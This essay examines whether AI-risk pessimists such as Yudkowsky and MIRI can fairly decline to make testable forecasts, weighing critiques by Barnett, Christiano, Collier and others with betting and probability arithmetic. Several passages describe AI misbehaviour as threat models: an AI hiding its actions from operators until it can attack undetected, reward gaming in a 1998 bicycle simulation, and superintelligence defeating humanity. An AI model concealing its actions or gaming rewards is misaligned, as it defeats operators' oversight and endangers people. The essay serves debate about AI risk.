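In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story of Sable, the AI that starts a plague, "isn't a prediction", because even a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely. If a story has ten turning points and each has a 70 per cent chance of going as described, the whole story has less than a 3 per cent chance of coming true. They think the outcome is more predictable because many paths lead to it.

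### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A pessimist who says "I can't predict the steps" is describing a limit of his own forecasting ability. His theory may still imply things about the near future that a better forecaster could work out. Similarly, a doctor can know that a disease is fatal but not which symptoms a patient will have next month, while a specialist might be able to predict them.

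"My view implies nothing about the steps" is a stronger claim, because it is about the theory. If it were true, every event before the end would be as likely on the pessimist's view as on any other, so none could be evidence for or against his view. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that his view does imply something about the steps. He expected ordinary growth until the end, and he told Christiano that trillions of dollars of yearly investment in AI, with revenues to match, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

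He expected so little to happen first because he thought regulation holds back the economy more than a lack of cleverness does. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if officials then take years to approve it. Elsewhere he guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Waymo was already running a driverless taxi pilot, so one reader took him to mean cars that could cross America by themselves.

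Yudkowsky told Christiano that they would both extend the same straight lines, meaning that their two theories predict the same steps until late. Suppose two people each give a trend a 90 per cent chance of continuing next year. Both have made a confident prediction, but the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the result can't favour either. If a third person gives the trend only a 30 per cent chance, either of the first two could bet against that person, and the trend continuing would favour their view by a factor of 3. The lack of a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky's theory is empty, only that Christiano may be the wrong opponent.

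### Processes with predictable ends

The case for endpoint claims has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some processes have an end that people can predict and a path that they can't.
2. The development of superintelligence is one of these processes, and it ends in doom.
3. So a person who says nothing about the path may still be right to be confident about the end.

The conclusion answers an objection to the pessimists, but it is not a reason to expect doom. Any such reason has to come from whatever supports the second premise.

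Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to defend the first premise in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the same website. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish 17 to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. If a club player can guess Stockfish's next move 40 per cent of the time, her chance of guessing all its moves in a 40-move game is about one in eight quadrillion, yet she can be almost certain of losing. If one of its moves looks like a blunder to her, she has probably missed something.

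She does know something about the path, though. She can predict that she won't be a queen ahead after 30 moves and that her position will tend to get worse. One of the easy calls Quirk found in the book is about the moves themselves. Somebody in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens.

Commenters on a 2024 statement of MIRI's strategy suggested other examples, such as chemical reactions. Chemists can often calculate the stable state a reaction will end in, even though the unstable compounds that form along the way are hard to observe. Their confidence rests on measured energies and a well-tested theory. But knowing the stable state doesn't tell them when the reaction will reach it. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, yet diamonds don't noticeably turn into graphite. Likewise, a pessimist could be right about where AI development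 tends to lead even if something, such as a treaty, keeps the world from getting there.

Radioactive decay is the clearest example. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or less than one in a billion billion. Here a physicist can also bet on the path, because she can give a probability for every moment before the end. The atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one minute, 75 per cent within two and 97 per cent within five. With a thousand such atoms, anyone could test her theory in the first minute, when about 500 of them should decay.

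Climate is a weaker example than it appears. One commenter argued that we can predict the climate in 2100 reasonably well but can't predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event. The proper comparison is between the climate in 2100 and in 2040, and the 2040 climate is easier to predict. A forecast for 2100 also depends on assumptions about the years in between, such as how much carbon people emit.

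The commenter answered with a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse by 2095, most likely around 2050. On those figures, we can be more confident that it will be gone in 2100 than that it will still be flowing in 2040. Climate scientists dispute such projections, but the logic is sound, and it is the same as for the atom. If people have good reason to expect an irreversible change, they can be more certain of the situation long after the change is due than around the time it is due.

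The first premise is therefore true. But in every example, the confidence comes from many earlier cases or a tested theory, and we have neither for superintelligence.

### Whether superintelligence is one of them

Barnett called the appeal to predictable endpoints "a cop-out". He accepts that ends are sometimes easier to predict than paths, and that somebody will probably build superintelligence one day. But he says nobody has reasonably defended applying this idea to the claim that doom is more than 80 per cent likely this century without a global pause, which he understands to be the view of several people at MIRI. His own estimate is below 20 per cent.

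He objects that the chess comparison assumes two sides. There are billions of people with different interests, and there may be many AI systems too, so it isn't obvious why all the humans should be one player and all the machines the other. A pessimist can answer that a divided humanity would play worse than a united one. That answer is good if the machines are united or can make deals with each other, but weaker if some of them side with people, which has no equivalent in chess.

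Barnett also asks why the AI should want to win. It might not be an agent with goals, or it might not want this kind of outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply to the second possibility, because they claim only that smart enough AIs will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". They expect such an AI to repurpose the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors, even if it has no interest in beating anyone.

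This reply makes the chess example much less important. Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, whereas the goals of a future AI are the main dispute. Stockfish's strength supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but not the claim that we would die as a result. The lottery is a better comparison for the second claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as aliens watching our ancestors could not have predicted ice cream. If only a tiny fraction of possible goals leave room for people, not knowing which goal an AI will get makes a bad outcome more likely.

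We know that a lottery ticket will lose because there are millions of possible draws and nobody is trying to make our numbers come up. AI companies, however, do try to give their systems acceptable goals, and Barnett points out that they train these systems on human data and test them in many situations. If someone at the lottery tried to rig the draw in our favour and succeeded half the time, we would win half the time, however many tickets there were. How often the rigging works corresponds to how difficult alignment is, so someone who already thinks alignment is easy has no reason to find the lottery example persuasive.

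Barnett also asks what winning means. An AI could get more resources than we have without killing us, as rich people do without killing poor ones. Pessimists reply, perhaps rightly, that an AI far more capable than any human would not have to leave us anything, so our survival would depend on what it wanted.

Barnett's most serious objection concerns equilibrium, the state that a process reaches and stays in. Chemists have strong reasons to think that a reaction will reach equilibrium and that they know what that state will be. Barnett has seen no compelling argument that a world with advanced AI must reach a particular state almost regardless of how people develop the technology. Even if it must, someone would need further evidence that everyone is dead in that state.

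One reader replied to Barnett that Leonardo da Vinci guessed people would fly because birds showed that flight was possible, even though he had no working machine and his designs had the wrong kind of wings. Human beings similarly show that intelligence is possible, and it seems arbitrary to assume that nothing can be smarter. The reader expected some kind of agent to transform most of the universe eventually, and didn't know how to make sure that it would be aligned. This is a good argument for caution, which Barnett accepts. But it doesn't establish a probability of 80 per cent, because there is no observed case of a superintelligence killing its makers comparable to Leonardo's example of birds flying.

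The pessimists' best reply is that an AI has many ways to defeat us and needs only one to work. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. The same arithmetic made the ten-step story so unlikely, but here it supports the pessimists.

But each of the ten ways requires an AI that would use it. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, the total falls to about 49 per cent. Quirk makes a similar distinction among the easy calls in the book. He agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would choose to, rather than dutifully serve the people who built it. He also thinks comparing doom with melting ice suggests almost as much confidence as we have in a law of nature.

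A prediction that depends on several easy calls is less certain than any one of them. If there are four, each 95 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all four are right is 81 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an easy call can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, who in 1972 survived a plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. Quirk would refuse to build a superintelligence whether the chance of disaster were 10, 50 or 90 per cent, so his policy doesn't depend on doom being an easy call, although a pessimist's betting odds do.

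### What a theory of the end implies about the middle

Another reader took a position between Barnett and the pessimists, arguing that someone who knows how a process will end can usually make some predictions about the steps from the same theory, though not answer every question about them. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. In 2020, people who forecast millions of Covid infections within five months also had a forecast for two months, though they might not have known how hard a vaccine would be to make.

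By this standard, it would be unfair to expect Yudkowsky to predict the income from Codex, which is more like the asteroid's colour. But it is fair to ask him to predict something like the asteroid's position, an observation we should make before the end if he is right and probably won't make if he is wrong.

Pessimists can reply that an asteroid moves smoothly and AI may not. Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Two reactors with almost identical designs can therefore behave in opposite ways, and someone watching only their power output would get little warning.

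Yudkowsky gives a second reason to expect no gradual warning: an AI's incentives may change suddenly. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators will probably do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught. If it becomes certain that it can hide everything, it may attack. Its ability to hide can therefore improve steadily without any attack before the final one. He also expected that some earlier, weaker AI would avoid doing things its operators would notice and dislike, and that this would delight them.

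This is a serious reply, but the reactor example also supports the other side. Yudkowsky notes that the first reactor, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it was critical. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team expected this, because they had measured the neutrons as they added each layer and worked out in advance which layer would start the reaction. The power output gave little warning, but they understood the process well enough to know what else to measure.

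Yudkowsky has no equivalent measurement for AI. When Christiano suggested tracking the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano proposed the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky said this would be cool to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important. A pessimist can't fairly be blamed for lacking measurements if nobody yet understands intelligence well enough to know what to measure, but without them he is in a much weaker position than Fermi to say that a threshold exists or what lies beyond it.

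A reader who shared some of Yudkowsky's worries had a theory which predicted that companies would build a fairly safe chatbot able to do many office jobs before anyone built a deadly AI. The reader doubted that getting this right would make anyone take the danger more seriously. Optimists expect such chatbots too, so the prediction can't distinguish the theory from its rivals.

The intermediate position is the most convincing of the three. Yudkowsky's theory has implications for the years before the end, including slow growth and limited investment. But most of them are either things optimists also expect or predictions that nothing unusual will happen, so they are a poor basis for a bet with someone who expects a quiet few years for other reasons.

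### Christiano's complaint

Christiano objected to what he saw as a double standard more than to the lack of forecasts. Yudkowsky had written of people who find gradual progress convincing and are then "caught flatfooted" by systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that anyone who says this must also be making some kind of prediction. He could accept that their real disagreement had no observable consequences before the end, but in that case, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions".

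Christiano said his view of advanced AI came from beliefs that also applied to ordinary questions, and he expected to forecast those better than Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals, and underestimated how steadily spending on AI would grow. He suspected that Yudkowsky would privately concede many of these questions and ask why they mattered. In that case, Christiano said, only his own view was exposed to evidence, which he considered an important asymmetry. If Yudkowsky expected to forecast anything better except the arrival of AGI, Christiano wanted him to say what it was.

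Yudkowsky answered that Christiano didn't need an opponent. Christiano could publish his view of the next five years and earn credit if it came true, and Yudkowsky would object wherever he disagreed. Christiano was the one claiming that the future was fairly predictable, while Yudkowsky said only that a trend might continue or might break. Yudkowsky added that people can always find a smooth graph after the event, once they know which graph to draw.

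But a person who thinks trends break more often can say how much more often. Christiano suggested a set of five questions, on each of which he gave a surprise a 5 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave it 20 per cent. If the questions were independent, no surprises would favour Christiano by a likelihood ratio of 2.4, and exactly one would favour Yudkowsky by 2.0. Yudkowsky could make this bet without knowing which trend would break, just as a physicist can predict a rate of decay without knowing which atom will decay. Someone who can't predict the steps has reason to give less extreme probabilities, but can still bet with them.

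Yudkowsky's defender pointed out that he had repeatedly offered something similar, a bet against a set of Christiano's predictions taken together. If Christiano gave each of ten independent trends a 90 per cent chance of continuing, he would expect all ten to continue only 35 per cent of the time, and Yudkowsky could bet that at least one would fail. TurnTrout objected that this left Christiano to take all the risk while Yudkowsky judged him against a private standard. The objection is fair until Yudkowsky names a figure. If he gave each trend a 75 per cent chance, he would expect all ten to continue about 6 per cent of the time, and the two could bet at the odds implied by any probability between 6 and 35 per cent.

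They could also have tested themselves by guessing past trends. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky had a mental picture of how chess engines had improved over time, and whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump. Someone who won't make predictions about next year can still write down a guess before looking at the graph. According to Christiano, though, Yudkowsky thought that predictions had to be made in advance.

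Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was the clearest example of what he wanted. He believed the company's AI chips sold for about ten times what they would without its lead over competitors. He expected rivals to catch up and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. Both this forecast and his doubts about an abrupt takeoff came from his belief that nobody stays far ahead in an industry where everyone is investing heavily. The same bet had gone against him over the previous year, when the semiconductor shares he had bought instead of Nvidia rose by 50 per cent and Nvidia rose by 70 per cent.

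Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano told him he was welcome to make a counter-prediction, but that if he didn't, he couldn't claim afterwards to have been proved right. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, which counts against Christiano's forecast, but under Christiano's rule Yudkowsky can't cite it as evidence that he was right.

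## Whether declining to bet is a sign of a weak model

Under Christiano's rule, a forecaster who stays silent loses only the right to claim credit later. Critics of the pessimists often go further and treat silence as a sign that the pessimists' model of AI is weak. This argument is much stronger against someone who won't give a probability than against someone who won't bet money on one.

### Refusing a stake and refusing a forecast

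In 2026 Grilo, still looking for opponents, tried to arrange a prepaid bet with nonn, a commenter who had been defending the case for AI risk. They were discussing a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. nonn suggested taking $1,000 immediately and repaying $2,000 plus interest in 2035. Grilo wanted at least $2,560 after inflation, to allow for what shares might earn by then and a one in four chance that nonn wouldn't pay. They nearly settled on double the original sum, multiplied by the growth of a world share fund up to the end of 2034. Then nonn, who was busy and unsure of the right probabilities, put the bet off for a month or two.

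Putting off this bet is very weak evidence of evasion or of a weak model. Suppose a pessimist discounts future money at the same rate as the share fund grows. She then gains only if she thinks that doom, or an abundance that makes money worthless, is more likely than not before the debt falls due. nonn had said that 2035 was "somewhat near my median", so the bet was worth roughly nothing to nonn in either direction.

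Other common reasons for refusing to bet are just as uninformative about whether the pessimist's model is weak. The odds may be bad, or she may need her savings for a house. She may have a religious objection to gambling. A $100 bet may not be worth an evening of arguing over definitions.

In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a Metaculus user's post about Yudkowsky, Christiano described some social drawbacks of betting. He thought there was a good chance that he and Yudkowsky would both come out of their Olympiad bet worse off. He said people find it easier to hold a lost bet against someone than to gloat about a win. He added that anyone who agrees to terms quickly has probably missed something obvious, and that the people most eager to accept an offer tend to know why it is a bad one.

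Publishing a probability avoids most of these problems because it ties up no money and needs no opponent, though it still takes time and can be embarrassing. One commenter argued that a prominent pessimist who names a date can only lose, because if he is right, everyone is dead, and if he is wrong, his opponents call him a crank and nobody listens when AI arrives five years later. Another replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so he was running that risk anyway.

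Yudkowsky has given his own reasons, which *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes. He thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking, fears that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and worries about other people's mental health. He concedes that he behaves like someone whose median date for AGI is well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky's years of telling everyone they were doomed must also have been bad for their mental health.

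Jotto999 has the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone who is very unsure when AGI will arrive can express that with a wide range, such as a 10 per cent chance before 2027 and a 10 per cent chance after 2070. If Yudkowsky's intuitions are good enough to justify shutting down an industry, they should also support a rough range of dates.

### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has already passed some test on weaker systems. They say it would be unreasonable to ask the two to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory about deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only predictions are about future superintelligence.

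Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before language models existed, have handled surprises. They say the two men foresaw neither this kind of AI nor how easily companies would get it to behave in a friendly way, but insisted each time that their theory was compatible with what had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares may have reinterpreted their earlier claims, or those claims may have been vague enough to fit anything. Either way, Barnett and colleagues think the result is a theory that explains events only after they have happened. They compare it to theology and consider it worse than belief in a flat Earth, which is false but is at least based on something people have seen.

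Mechanize's founders want to automate all valuable work, so a reader might discount their complaint. Clara Collier's criticism is harder to discount because she seriously worries about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the same book, she found its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that help them and rely on pure reason when facts don't. Their chapter on why AI would kill us answers only objections that people had already made by 2008, and their conclusion hadn't changed even though the technology had changed completely since then.

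### What growing confidence implies

Suppose a pessimist puts doom at 60 per cent, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that some chatbot will cause a serious scandal this year. If a scandal would raise her estimate to 70 per cent, a year without one must lower it to 20 per cent, because the two possible results have to average out at what she believes now:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.

If she would stay at 60 per cent after a quiet year, her expected estimate at the end of the year is 68 per cent, so her estimate should already be 68 per cent. The rule that a current estimate should equal the expected future estimate is called conservation of expected evidence. It allows the possible rise and fall to differ in size, because a result that she strongly expects can raise her confidence only a little, while its absence can lower it a lot.

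TurnTrout used the rule to criticise MIRI, whose researchers seem to have grown more confident of doom over the years. If events made them more confident, those events must have been more likely under their theory than under rival theories, and other events would have made them less confident. So they had predictions they could have stated all along, but in TurnTrout's experience, MIRI's sympathisers deny this.

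Collier's review contains a good example. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected it to end up with alien values because improving itself would warp the values they gave it. The 2025 book argues that AI systems are likely to have alien values because companies grow them through training instead of writing them. If that is a reason, Yudkowsky should have been less worried in 2006, when he expected hand-written AI. If he was equally worried, he can't use the way companies build AI as evidence.

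The rule also restricts the critics. TurnTrout pointed out that nobody can count the success of language models against a theory that makes no predictions about them. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing this. They call the theory untestable, but they also say it would most naturally lead us to expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. Making a failed prediction is a different fault from being untestable. They could reply that the theory did make this prediction until Yudkowsky and Soares explained it away.

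TurnTrout's argument does not apply to pessimists who grew more confident by thinking. As one reader noted, a mathematician can come to know a theorem without observing anything new. But other mathematicians can check a proof, while capable people have read MIRI's arguments for years without agreeing that they work.

Another pessimist said they had changed their mind because other researchers kept giving bad reasons for their views on alignment, and the flaws in those researchers' approaches became easier to see. The pessimist therefore predicted that people will still have no clear theory of alignment. This prediction is testable, since a clear theory next year would count heavily against it. But Barnett and colleagues would probably predict the same thing, because they expect companies to make AI safer by fixing problems as they appear, without any grand solution.

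### How the pessimists reply

In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, nonn argued that it makes no sense to answer a logical argument by citing a lack of empirical evidence. If the dangerous behaviour needs a very capable AI, weaker systems won't show it, or will show it in forms that are trivial to correct. When researchers provoke such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the result as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

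S.K., a LessWrong user who replied to the essay, applied this to the friendliness of today's chatbots. No existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so an AI that knows this has no reason to try. Suppose we would catch a current model plotting against humanity 2 per cent of the time if alignment is hard, and 1 per cent of the time if it is easy. Not catching one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, which is almost no evidence that alignment is easy. S.K. may be right, but a pessimist who says that good behaviour means little in weak systems should also say how capable a system must be before its good behaviour counts.

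Another reader argued that the evidence would be missing even if the pessimists were right. Their claim is that almost any goal, pursued well enough, leads to human extinction. Researchers could test this by putting an AI in a simulated world and seeing whether the simulated people died. But any world simple enough to study has an easy remedy, such as heavily penalising the few actions that can kill people. Nobody can list all such actions in the real world. The claim would therefore fail every test we can run today, even if it were true of the real world. The reader concluded that the lack of proof should neither lower nor raise anyone's estimate of the chance of doom.

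Kokotajlo thinks critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". In his view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the pessimists and the optimists expect the same events until it is too late, their theories are equally testable, so critics can't fault only one of them for being unfalsifiable. He thinks critics should instead say that they found doom unlikely to begin with and don't expect to see anything that would change their minds.

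One reader disagreed and gave the Second Coming as an example. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes everyone who said he never would, but if he doesn't, believers can go on waiting. Kokotajlo replied that believers must give tomorrow at least some small probability, so every day without a return is slight evidence against them. The same is true of doom, though the evidence builds up very slowly. If a pessimist gives doom a 2 per cent chance in each of the next ten years and an optimist gives it almost none, ten years without doom have a likelihood ratio of about 0.82 for the pessimist's view against the optimist's.

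The comparison works differently for the conditional claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If somebody builds a superintelligence and people are still alive decades later, everyone will see that the claim was false. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to see that the optimists were wrong, so only the pessimists can be publicly proven wrong on this question.

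The optimists have not taken many risks either. In 2024 Barnett put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within five years at around 1 per cent. If the true chance were 20 per cent, he would still look right four times out of five. His bets on explosive growth are riskier, but they don't test his views on doom.

Kokotajlo also complained that critics forget which claims they used to reject. By his account, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while other people said that it wasn't coming and wouldn't kill anyone if it did. He says those people now accept that AGI is coming, but claim that it won't kill everyone and that the contrary view is untestable. He is right that MIRI made a risky prediction about the importance of AI and that it turned out to be correct. But Barnett also expects AI to transform the economy, so that prediction can't settle his disagreement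 with MIRI.

Pessimists deserve less credit for predicting how current AIs misbehave. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay pointed out that researchers had seen AI systems game their rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a program being trained to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target learned to collect more reward by riding in circles.

Most of the forum discussion was about money. One commenter distrusted Barnett and his co-founders because they could get rich from AI, and another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. Barnett said he formed his views before he thought of starting a company. None of this is evidence of whether either side's theory is testable.

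### What the record shows

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit after every fall in the market. A real track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, and each must be written down in advance, include a probability, and be clear enough for everyone to agree on the result.

Little of what people cite for or against Yudkowsky meets all four conditions. He lost his 2016 bets on AlphaGo and Trump, and won the Olympiad bet. He said in a comment on his bet with Caplan that he was on the same side as the superforecasters in both 2016 bets, so those losses hardly set him apart from the best forecasters. The Trump bet had nothing to do with AI. In the AlphaGo bet he underestimated a machine, which is not the mistake his critics usually accuse him of.

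Three bets are also far too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if they had all been at equal odds, a good forecaster who wins 60 per cent of such bets would win exactly one in three 29 per cent of the time, and someone tossing a coin would do so 38 per cent of the time. In 2022 a public registry, which may include the 2016 bets, listed two losses and no wins for Yudkowsky. He had risked 1 to win 20 in one of them. If he thought he had a 10 per cent chance of winning, that bet was excellent even though he expected to lose it.

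Yudkowsky also claims credit for less formal predictions. In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer after AI news that hadn't surprised him. He mocked the forecasters on Twitter and wondered whether they should forecast what their forecast would be in three years. A month later the forecast moved closer by about as much again. When Jotto999 criticised him, he replied that he had implicitly predicted the second move and deserved credit for it.

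Eli Tyre answered that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the tweet. Another commenter, artifex, doubted that the prediction was difficult. A similar Metaculus forecast for general AI stood at 2036 in July 2022, 2043 that September and 2038 some time later. A forecast that varies this much will probably move five years closer at some point in any three-year period. Kokotajlo did agree with Yudkowsky that the forecasters should have moved earlier, because the system that startled them in May only combined methods that were already public.

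People also argue about who won Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson on whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI. Hanson had predicted that machines would learn to use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, well before they could learn from ordinary human writing, and language models have proved him wrong. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth overall, especially about general methods, and called Hanson's 300-year timeline crazy. But he thought events had counted against the idea that nine people could take over the world, since AI projects already cost billions of dollars. A year later, OpenAI credited almost 300 people with work on GPT-4.

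Judgements like these depend heavily on which old claims a person looks up. Ben Garfinkel acknowledged in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that the way he found his examples affects how much weight readers should give them. He had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. One of Yudkowsky's defenders accused Jotto999 of welcoming Garfinkel's post after rejecting the same kind of evidence when it favoured Yudkowsky. Jotto999 agreed that the post wasn't a real track record either.

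### Telling principle from weakness

A record this thin can't show whether someone's reluctance to forecast is principled, so it is better to look at how they handle evidence, including whether they announced the reluctance before the evidence came in. Yudkowsky mostly did. About a year before ChatGPT appeared, he had already limited his confident claims to the final outcome and predicted that early AIs would be well behaved, so he did not invent this explanation after chatbots turned out to be friendly.

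He does less well on the speed of progress. According to Collier, he once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. After reading an earlier version of her review, he said his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees and says a fast takeoff was central to earlier versions of his case. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem, because they proposed their "human drives" theory after they knew about the six cases of misbehaviour it was meant to explain.

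People who decline to bet on principle should also be reluctant to count evidence that supports their view. Yudkowsky and Soares give a model's scandals far more weight than its friendliness. Barnett and colleagues tend to do the opposite, counting millions of friendly conversations in their favour and treating strange behaviour in response to deliberately hostile prompts as weak evidence about future systems. Either side could justify weighting the two kinds of evidence somewhat differently, but only by stating the weights before the next result.

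It also matters whether a person can name an observation that would change their mind. Christiano did this for the Olympiad. Kokotajlo holds a milder version of MIRI's views on AGI, and Barnett says he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's opinions unfalsifiable because Kokotajlo has published so many detailed forecasts. A pessimist can believe in doom and still forecast the years before it, which makes it harder to excuse those who don't try. In their essay, Barnett and his colleagues demand testable predictions but don't name any future observation that would persuade them they were wrong.

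Yudkowsky has changed his mind on important matters. He has admitted that he was wrong about neural networks. He says he changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 when he realised that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s when he decided that researchers wouldn't solve it in time. Both changes made him gloomier. He has mocked forecasters for moving in predictable directions when a sane person's beliefs should wander at random. By that standard, two gloomy changes could easily be chance, but a third would start to look suspicious.

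The last check is whether people lower their confidence to account for what they can't test. Suppose a pessimist would put the chance of doom at 95 per cent if her argument is sound and 10 per cent otherwise. If she gives the untested argument an even chance of being sound, her estimate should be about 53 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, she must be 94 per cent sure of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of doom if anyone builds a superintelligence, so they are claiming at least that much confidence in reasoning that they say nobody can fully test in advance.

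Some optimists fail in the same way. Grilo's figure of one in ten million a year comes to about one in 100,000 over a century. Barnett, who is no pessimist, has put the risk of extinction from AI this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If Grilo gave even a 1 per cent chance that Barnett's lower figure is right, his estimate would have to be about a hundred times higher.
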